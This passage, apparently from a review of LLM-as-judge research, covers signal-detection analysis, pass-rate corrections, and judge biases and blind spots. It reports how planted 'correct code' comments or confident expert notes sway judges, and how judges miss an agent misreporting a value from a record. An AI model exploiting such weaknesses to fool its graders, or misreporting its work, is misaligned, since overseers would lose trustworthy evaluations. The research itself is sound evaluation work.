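Chen and colleagues conclude that traces move the threshold and leave sensitivity intact. In the pooled results for unlabeled reviews, $d'$ was 2.42 without a trace and 2.68 with the longest one, while $c$ moved from −0.94 to −1.58 and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The conclusion is less certain for Qwen, the most susceptible judge. Its reported values of $c$ and its false-alarm rates imply that its measured $d'$ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7. But Qwen apparently caught every flawed recommendation in both conditions, and with a perfect hit rate the measured $d'$ is only a lower bound. Qwen's sensitivity could have stayed at 2.2 if its true hit rate rose from about 99% to more than 99.99%, and 57 judgments of flawed recommendations in each condition are too few to detect that change.

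A more important limit is that the excerpts always included the review showing which single requirement a wrong recommendation violated. The experiment therefore shows that a reassuring trace doesn't make these judges disregard evidence in front of them. It leaves open whether such a trace would keep a judge from finding a hidden error. The judges of programming feedback had a harder task in this respect, because they had to work out for themselves what a student's code did and whether the comment about it was right.

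The two experiments also used different models and instructions, so we can't tell from them why one set of judges was lenient and the other strict. They do show that LLM judges aren't inherently one or the other. Strictness isn't always a fault, either. With unlabeled reviews, a detailed trace cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half the recommendations are wrong, that trade is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

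### Moving the threshold without changing sensitivity

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to a different decision, whether a model should act, for example by calling a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), which is the average of a model's accuracy on cases that called for action and its accuracy on cases that didn't. But gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

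The researchers then tried to move only the threshold. They altered four models' internal activations to make them more likely to act, and trained an unaltered copy of each model to imitate the altered one. The thresholds moved toward acting without a significant change in sensitivity, and accuracy on new questions rose by one to five percentage points. When they instead trained the same models on correct answers, sensitivity increased and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. The models' original thresholds for acting were too high, but most of the possible improvement came from better telling the cases apart.

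*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns against comparing two judges at their default thresholds. Plotting a judge's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the default is a single point on it. Suppose one judge has a $d'$ of 1.08 and a neutral threshold, so it catches 70% of flaws with 30% false alarms. Another has a $d'$ of 2 but is so lenient that it catches only 60%, with 4% false alarms. The second judge is better at telling good from bad, because at 30% false alarms it would catch 93% of flaws.

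A commercial model usually offers no threshold to adjust. The paper's solution is to ask each judge for a grade on a scale and let the evaluator choose the cutoff. This works less well when a judge uses only a few grades, because the evaluator then has few cutoffs to choose from.

The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ also assume that both bell curves have the same width, in which case plotting $z(H)$ against $z(FA)$ gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52. Judges may not show the same pattern when they look for flaws, but with a slope of 0.6, the agreeable judge would catch only about 52% of invalid comments at 30% false alarms, rather than 70%.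 Measuring a judge at several cutoffs is therefore safer than extrapolating from one.

Cacioli also found that temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not work as a threshold control. Raising it shifted the criterion but also increased the measured separation between right and wrong answers, even as the share of right answers fell.

### Correcting a pass rate

When the goal is to estimate how often a model's answers are correct, statistics can undo some of a judge's mistakes. Let $p$ be the true pass rate, TPR the share of sound answers that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of flawed answers that it accepts. In the earlier notation, TPR is $1 - FA$ and FPR is $1 - H$. The observed pass rate is then

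$$p_{\text{obs}} = \text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1 - p)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. The agreeable judge has a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, this judge will pass 87.6% of them. If the model improves to 70%, the judge will pass only 89.7%. The correction recovers the true rates of 60% and 70%.

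*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an imperfect judge's uncorrected rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, it overrates models whose true rate is below 75% and underrates those above it. For the agreeable judge that threshold is about 95%, so almost every model will look better than it is.

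Correction makes the estimate less precise because dividing by TPR − FPR multiplies the sampling error by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. With 1,000 answers and a true pass rate of 60%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for the observed rate and about 5 points for the corrected rate. People could reach the same precision as the corrected rate by labeling just under 100 answers. The multiplier depends on the judge's threshold as well as its sensitivity. For the same judge at a neutral threshold, it would be only about 2.4.

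That calculation assumes that the evaluator knows TPR and FPR exactly. People have to label a calibration set to estimate them, which adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues asked when using human labels to correct a judge's pass rate is better than estimating the pass rate directly from those labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be the better use. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction still reduced the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates for all six models they evaluated on Chatbot Arena.

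Reusing one calibration set for several models saves work, but it assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where the rates differed widely. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they came from Qwen. Its TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

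| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared rates, the correction made the error larger and still produced an interval that excluded zero. Separate rates removed the false confidence but left the estimate too imprecise to use. PPI++ starts from the human-labeled average and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, relying less on them when they carry little information. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

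Assuming shared error rates doesn't always cause such trouble. Jain and colleagues also assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every model, and estimated those rates together with each model's share of valid comments. They estimated the share for a sixth model with an average error of 1.2 points when they had human labels for five others. Without any human labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points.

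Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that when failures are rare, getting the assumed false-alarm rate right matters most, because nearly all the answers are sound. If 5% of answers are failures, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases their estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed hit rate.

No such correction repairs individual verdicts. Of 1,000 answers that include 600 correct ones, the agreeable judge will accept 576 correct and 300 incorrect answers. The formula recovers the total of 600 but doesn't identify the 300 mistakes among the 876 accepted answers, so it can't help anyone choose the best answer or give each answer the right reward in training. Even the average becomes unrecoverable as the gap between TPR and FPR approaches zero, because when the two are equal, the judge passes the same share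 of answers however good the model is.

### What sensitivity and threshold leave open

Low sensitivity can come from bad weights as well as from poor perception. Judge M, from the earlier example, perceives correctness accurately but gives it a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 2. Suppose polish has a standard deviation of 1 among both correct and incorrect answers. An error then lowers M's score by 1, but differences in polish spread the scores with a standard deviation of 2, so M's $d'$ is only 0.5. With the true weights of 3 and 1, it would be 3. A judge with the true weights that perceives only a sixth of the difference in correctness would also have a $d'$ of 0.5. Comparing each flawed answer with an otherwise identical correct version removes differences in polish, but even then a judge that misses the flaw and one that detects it but gives it no weight can give the same verdicts.

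The judge's apparent threshold is also ambiguous. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that an animal may lean toward one of two choices because its perception is biased or because its decision is, and that a single response curve can't separate the two. Similarly, a judge that perceives every answer as slightly more correct than it is will look lenient, even if it applies the right standard to what it perceives.

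A model's preference for a particular word can also look like a strict or lenient threshold. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions, asking for instance whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "No". Developers could check a judge in a similar way by asking it both whether an answer is correct and whether it contains an error.

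No threshold, however, can explain a sensitivity below zero. If the two curves have the same width and flawed answers produce more evidence of a flaw on average, the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate at every threshold. A judge that consistently rejects sound work more often than flawed work must be counting some evidence in the wrong direction, for example by marking answers down for a plain style when the plain ones tend to be right. A judge that has to pick the better of two answers can't accept both, so leniency can't explain why the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested on deliberately misleading pairs agreed with people less often than a coin flip would.

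## Which irrelevant features sway a judge?

The most direct way to look for a weighting error is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. For example, if a judge picks whichever of two answers comes first, even after they are swapped, it is responding to order rather than quality. Researchers have run similar tests on length, formatting, claimed authorship and other people's opinions. All of these still sway some judges, but the effects vary widely between models and tasks.

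### An early catalogue

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, listed twelve biases and built CALM, a system that measures them automatically. A judge first compares two answers. CALM then alters one answer or the judge's instructions, for example by adding a made-up book citation, and the judge compares again. If $y_i$ is the original verdict on pair $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the verdict after the change, the robustness rate is the share of the $N$ verdicts that stay the same:

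$$RR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_i = \hat{y}_i)$$

The six judges also repeated their comparisons with nothing changed, because a judge that picks its words partly at random will sometimes give a different verdict on the same input.

| Change | Share of verdicts that stayed the same | Share with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | 0.57–0.83 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Adding a fake citation | 0.66–0.87 | 0.86–0.93 |
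| Saying that most people prefer one answer | 0.61–0.79 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Lengthening an answer | 0.88–0.98 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Making the tone emotional | 0.65–0.80 | 0.97–1.00 |

GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts after the fake citation and 85.6% when nothing changed (last column), so the citation had little measurable effect on it. Claude 3.5 kept only 61.0% of its verdicts when told what most people preferred, compared with 91.5% when nothing changed.

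The rows are not directly comparable because the tests of length and tone used mathematics and science questions with one clearly better answer, while the others used pairs closer in quality, where verdicts are easier to change. The robustness rate also doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. Researchers still use the catalogue, as in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), but several newer studies also measure the direction of the change.

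### Position

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested how much the order of two answers sways a judge. Each of 21 judges saw pairs of answers in both orders, taken from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human preferences. The paper measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Rerunning the same comparison would not have exposed Qwen's bias toward one position, because its reliability across repeated runs was 0.992.

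Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when the gap is zero, because the judge may switch to the first answer on some pairs and to the second on others, and these switches can cancel out. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder set.

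Even strong judges can depend on the order in which answers appear when the comparison is subjective. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), judges compared versions of a chatbot's answer that placed an advertisement differently. Swapping the order of the versions changed an average of 21–32% of the verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A judge can also favor one position very consistently. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in only one.

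The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and call a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with five judges on MT-Bench. Agreement with people rose by 4.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by at most 3 points for the others. On a test set in which one answer is always better, the same remedy lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. A judge that follows the order is right half the time by luck, but swapping detects these verdicts and replaces them with ties, which never count as right.

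### Length

To test whether judges favor length, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer at −0.12. In a control test, the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that didn't favor padding preferred longer answers when the extra length added content.

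More reassuringly, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011 across their 21 judges. It was below 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which were tested in both studies. But they used naturally occurring pairs, in which length varies along with quality, so a judge that favors longer answers could show no correlation if those answers happened to be weaker. An experiment that changes only the length avoids this problem, although Soumik's depends on one model's style of padding.

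Leaderboards can correct for length statistically. Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that this adjusts the overall win rate but changes no individual verdict. Like the correction for pass rates, it therefore can't help with best-of-n selection or training, where reward models often favor longer answers too.

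### Formatting

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's experiments. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. On the scale used for length, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

The four model judges with the strongest preferences chose Markdown 73–97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people who judged 30 of the pairs. The human sample is small, but it suggests that these judges give formatting more weight than readers do, even if Markdown is easier to read.

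Reasoning step by step before the verdict reduced the preference to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A prompt that combined reasoning with explicit criteria, run in both orders, left Gemini at 0.74 and raised Claude to 0.73. Converting both answers to the same format before judging should work better, because it removes the difference in formatting.

### Labels and claims about quality

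A label can sway a judge even when the answer stays the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored answers labeled 2025 over answers labeled 1950. They also favored answers credited to an expert most, followed by those credited to a human, a language model, and an unknown source. These effects can be systematic but small, as the source labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by only about 4–7% on one set of questions.

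When an LLM judges code, a bare claim of correctness can sway it more than a claim of expertise. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added comments to correct and incorrect programs without changing what the programs did. A comment saying "correct code" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect programs by 9–12 points, depending on the programming language, while a comment crediting an expert lowered it by only 1–4 points. Comments that misdescribed the program's task had the largest effect, lowering accuracy on correct programs by 22–27 points.

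When the "correct code" comment was added to C++ programs, GPT-4o's hit rate fell from 58.4% to 49.0% and its false-alarm rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. In terms of signal detection theory, its sensitivity, $d'$, barely changed (from 1.47 to 1.60), while its criterion, $c$, rose from 0.52 to 0.83. The comment made GPT-4o more lenient but no worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. That fits a judge that adds some credit for the comment. If the comment had led GPT-4o to skip its checks, sensitivity should have fallen.

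Reasoning also gives some protection against stated opinions. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, told a small judge, Qwen 3 4B, that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. Its consistency was 87% without reasoning and 92% with it. Reasoning raised consistency from 83% to 91% when the order of the answers changed, and from 74% to 83% when the worse answer was padded.

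### An expert's note against a judge's own evidence

Judges increasingly have tools for checking an AI agent's work. Some can run the agent's code, inspect its files or query the database it changed. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges give more weight to their own findings than to someone else's opinion, using four judges and five sets of agent tasks.

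Notes contradicting an LLM judge's verdict overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the tasks. Each judge graded an agent's work three times to establish a majority verdict, then graded the same work three more times with a contradicting note added. One such note said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently determined that the agent had left some requirements unmet. In one case, a judge confirmed that the agent had copied all 200 rows of a database and gave the work 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same rows but gave 0.70 and failed the agent.

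Notes that asserted a problem swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than notes that asked it to check for one, and "definitely" swayed it more than "might". On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work.

Three language models then compared each harmful reversal with the judge's run without the note, and assigned it to one of three classes:

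- **Over-trust:** the judge investigated much as before and reached the same conclusion, but then changed its verdict to match the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invented evidence or a requirement that supported the note.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge searched less and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

Over-trust is a weighting error, because the judge perceived the evidence correctly but gave the note more weight. The other two are perception errors caused by the note. Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6, while the two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly.

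These classes leave out a fourth possibility, that a judge gathers the same evidence but reads it differently, for instance by treating a harmless warning in a log as a sign of failure. Brown and colleagues sometimes describe their judges as reinterpreting the evidence, but their definition of over-trust requires the judge to have reached its original conclusion first. The difference matters in practice because withholding the note until the judge has written down its findings would prevent a slanted reading, but the judge could still defer to the note afterward. The shares are somewhat uncertain because the classification relies on what the judges wrote, and because Opus 4.7 both classified the reversals and was one of the judges.

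The best remedy was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With the warning, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 5% of its correct verdicts after reading a note, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Since every note contradicted Sonnet's verdict, notes given without the warning lowered overall accuracy only if Sonnet's accuracy with no notes was above 62.5%. An expert's opinion is evidence, so ignoring it completely would also be a weighting error.

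### When the more attractive answer is worse

A test can pair a clearly better answer with a worse one that has superficial appeal, instead of editing answers. LLMBar, which Soumik used alongside MT-Bench, contains 419 such comparisons. If a user asks for a single sentence, for example, the worse answer might be a polished essay. A judge that relies on polish will do badly on these comparisons even if polish usually goes with quality.

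The five judges chose the better answer in 66.5% to 83.5% of 200 sampled comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% and Llama's from 66.5% to 70.5%, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. Giving the judges a list of five general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, raised no judge's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 8.

A judge can choose wrongly on LLMBar because it fails to detect that an answer breaks the instruction or because it gives the instruction too little weight. Reasoning could have corrected either error, so Claude's improvement doesn't show which one it had been making.

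### Estimating a judge's weights

Other researchers try to estimate how much each criterion counts. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judges for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria. Across the models under evaluation, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

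These correlations don't show how heavily the judge weighs each criterion, because better models tend to do well on several criteria at once, and a judge may form an overall impression and then rate style to match. Feuer and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing one model's answers. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compared with 63% for compressing the answers and 96% for making them sarcastic. They attribute the difference to the judge's priorities. However, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may have missed many of the false facts, since noticing them takes more knowledge than noticing sarcasm.

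*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) draws nearly the same distinction between perception and weighting errors. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. (This figure omits two judges with severe position bias and counts only attribute judgments that stayed the same when the answers were swapped.) Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most, at 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Even when judges agree on an attribute, they may both be wrong.

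Cao and colleagues then estimated each judge's weights by predicting its overall choices from its attribute judgments. The weights were stable across halves of the data but differed between judges, even when all the estimates used the same attribute judgments. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Such estimates describe some judges better than others. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts but only 10% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B, even with a formula that let criteria interact.

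Cao and colleagues kept the judges' attribute judgments but learned new weights from reference labels. This helped every judge and raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. When they instead named the six most important attributes in the judge's instructions, three of four judges did worse than with new weights on the same six attributes, and the fourth did about equally well. For one judge, the instructions improved accuracy but moved its estimated weights further from the target, so naming a criterion evidently doesn't determine how much weight a judge gives it.

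More specific criteria can still help. Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen 3 4B detailed rules for safety questions, including what a proper refusal looks like, and its accuracy rose from 84% to 95%. Reasoning alone raised it only to 88%.

### When is a preference a bias?

A preference for longer answers is sometimes reasonable, unlike a preference for whichever answer comes second. In Cao and colleagues' data, longer answers tended to be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another, so a judge with a fixed preference for length would look sensible on the first and biased on the second.

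A judge may also rely on appearance because it can't assess the substance. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice 32% of the time, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers made the more informative answer the wrong choice 50% of the time, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would score similarly, at 68% and 50%.

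When perception is this poor, relying on informativeness can be the right policy. Suppose a judge reads the image correctly only 60% of the time, and its mistakes don't depend on which answer is more informative. Its reading then gives odds of 1.5 to 1, while informativeness gives odds of about 2.1 to 1 in the original data. When the two conflict, the judge should choose the more informative answer. If it read images correctly 90% of the time, its reading would give odds of 9 to 1, and the judge should follow its reading. The first judge will look biased toward informativeness, but improving it requires better perception of the image.

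### What a changed verdict proves

If an edit changes only an irrelevant feature and reliably changes the verdict, that feature has undue influence. This doesn't show that the judge perceived the relevant features. Suppose two judges compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both give correctness its proper weight of 3 points and wrongly add 1 point to whichever answer comes second. The first judge detects the error, so the correct answer leads by 3 points on correctness and wins in either order. The second judge misses the error, so the answers tie on correctness and whichever comes second wins. Swapping the order therefore changes only the second judge's verdict, although both judges give order the same undue weight.

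How often an irrelevant feature changes a verdict depends on what the judge can perceive as well as how it weighs features. Norman and colleagues found more order effects on the harder questions, perhaps because many of the judges were less able to tell which answer was correct.

Some edits can also cause a judge to misread the text. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos and informal spelling to passages that judges were checking for social bias. At a realistic level of noise, this changed about 2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and up to 12% of Llama 3.1 8B's, mostly from neutral to biased. The judges may have counted the spelling against the passages or misread what the passages said.

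A judge can still miss flaws after an irrelevant influence is removed. In Moon and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted 51% of the incorrect C++ programs with the "correct code" comment and still accepted 42% without any comment.

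## Which flaws do judges fail to notice?

Judges sometimes miss a flaw because they weren't given the evidence needed to notice it, or because they had the evidence but didn't register it. They can also miss omissions, such as an allergy left out of a medical note, because no sentence in the text is wrong.

### Damaging good answers on purpose

Researchers can find out what judges miss by damaging good answers in known ways and checking whether the scores fall. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then add errors of 22 kinds to its answers. Students checked the 1,884 damaged answers. The test set, called FBI, also contains 516 answers with harmless edits, such as paraphrases, to test whether a judge reacts to those too.

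On average, the five judges missed more than half of the damage. GPT-4-Turbo was the best of them when the judges had no reference answer. When it gave only a score, with no explanation, it failed to lower that score for many of the damaged answers:

| Damage | Share missed |
|---|---|
| An important fact removed | 94% |
| Misspelled words | 89% |
| A wrong name in place of the right one | 67% |
| A fact replaced with its opposite | 57% |
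| A calculation error | 19% |

Some of these misses were probably weighting errors. A judge may notice a misspelling but decide that it doesn't deserve a lower score, and some explanations did mention errors that didn't affect the score. But counting those explanations as detections raised the detection rate only slightly, so the judges apparently failed to notice most of the errors.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its score raised the share of factual damage it caught from 33% to 46%. It also raised the share of harmless edits that changed the score from 17% to 29%, so part of the gain may have come from changing scores more often in general. The pattern was more extreme in Llama 3 70B. Given the original answer as a reference, it almost never gave full marks to a damaged answer, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless edits.

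Researchers still use the method. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), for example, damages the reasoning steps, tool calls and final reports of research agents. Newer judges notice many more of the errors that appear in the text. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on step-by-step explanations of moral judgments. The models caught 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details, but only 30–68% of omissions.

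Repeating the test didn't solve the problem. Park and colleagues ran it five times on each of 50 explanations with an omission, and individual runs caught 28% of the omissions. If the runs had been independent, about 81% of the omissions would have been caught at least once. Only 42% were, so the model kept missing the same ones.

### When the judge never sees the evidence

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, varied how much of an AI agent's work a judge could see. The agent looked up patients and ordered tests and drugs in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold change in dose, or an order placed without the required laboratory check. Six open-weight judges assessed the correct and faulty runs separately.

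To score the judges, Ghafouri used paired discrimination. Among $n$ pairs, let $b_{10}$ be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and $b_{01}$ the number in which it flags only the correct one. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}.$$

$\Delta$ equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate over the same pairs. A perfect judge has a $\Delta$ of 1. A judge that flags runs at random has a $\Delta$ of zero, and so does one that flags every run, even though it catches every error.

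Now suppose the agent skips a laboratory check but places the same order and gives the same final answer. A judge that sees only the task and the final answer receives the same text for the correct run and the faulty one. Any difference between its two verdicts is due to chance, so its expected $\Delta$ is zero whatever model, prompt or threshold it uses.

The results fit this argument. The table shows what happened when the instructions told the judges to examine each step:

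| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the error | Δ, final answer changed by the error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With a more general instruction, judges that saw only the final answer also had a $\Delta$ of −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged, with 56% false alarms. Errors that changed the answer were just as hard to detect from the answer alone, because a judge that can't look up a potassium level, for example, can't tell whether it is wrong.

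The hit rate alone would have made the judges look much better at noticing errors. Under the general instruction, they flagged 89% of the 12 errors with the greatest potential for harm when they saw only the final answer. None of those errors changed the final answer, so the judges must have been about as likely to flag the correct versions.

Giving a judge the source document helps it more than using a stronger model does. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges from three model tiers had balanced accuracies of 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, where guessing gives 0.5. The worst judge with the document reached 0.775.

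Judges missed some errors even when they had the full record. Ghafouri's judges had a $\Delta$ of 0.83 to 0.93 on wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 when the agent misreported a value that was in the record. In most of these misses the judge didn't notice the contradiction, although in a few it acknowledged the contradiction in its explanation and still called the run safe. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning lowered $\Delta$ for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning made the false value seem more credible.

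Medical training didn't prevent such misses. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught them all. Ghafouri's experiment covers only one simulated system with short tasks. Stronger judges might do better on misreported values, but not on errors that leave no trace in what they see.

### Searching 100 hours of video

A judge can't always be shown everything. In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) asked models to compare two answers to questions about collections of roughly 100 hours of video. The answers differed only in visual details. No judge could process a whole collection, so a search system chose 64 clips of 30 seconds each and gave the judge two frames from each clip, along with a transcript or audio.

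The best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, picked the better answer in 75.4% of 630 pairs. In a sample of 152 pairs, human annotators agreed with the intended answer 93.0% of the time. Islam and Song then examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had gotten wrong:

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The search didn't find the clip with the deciding evidence | 61% |
| The search found the clip, but the frames missed the deciding moment | 15% |
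| Other clips misled the judge, and it failed to identify the right visual cues | 16% |
| The judge misread the deciding frame | 6% |
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 2% |

So in about 76% of the errors, the judge never received the deciding image. The study uses "perception errors" only for misread frames, but this report also counts failures to identify the right cues in the available frames.

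Better search alone might not fix most of these errors. When Islam and Song restricted the search to the two relevant video segments, about an hour in total, Qwen 3.7 Flash improved only from 67.5% to 73.6%, which removed about a fifth of its errors. But the system still had to choose a few frames from that hour, so the judge could have missed the deciding moment.

### When the flaw is something missing

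Omissions are harder to find because the text being graded can look correct even to a judge that has all the evidence. In three published audits of AI scribes, which draft notes from recordings of medical consultations, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in the notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that read both the transcript and the note can find omissions.

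The researchers first had to create notes with known omissions. They couldn't treat clinicians' notes as complete, because all 98 they checked differed from the transcripts in at least one material way. Instead, they had models extract the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made flawed copies, which gave them 500 pairs. The flawed note lacks a fact or its main statement in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main experiments used 495 of the pairs.

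Fox and colleagues also use the term "paired discrimination", but they define it as a win rate: the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its sound twin, with ties counting as half. Guessing therefore gives 0.5 instead of 0. For yes-or-no verdicts, the win rate $W$ and Ghafouri's $\Delta$ are related by

$$W = \frac{1 + \Delta}{2}.$$

A win rate of 0.9 thus corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 0.8.

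The eight judge designs combined three choices. The judge checked either whether the transcript supported the note or also whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and it did so either once or eight times. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model without extended reasoning. Their win rates were 0.79–0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 on omissions. Four of them show the pattern:

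| Judge design | Win rate, added or altered | Win rate, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
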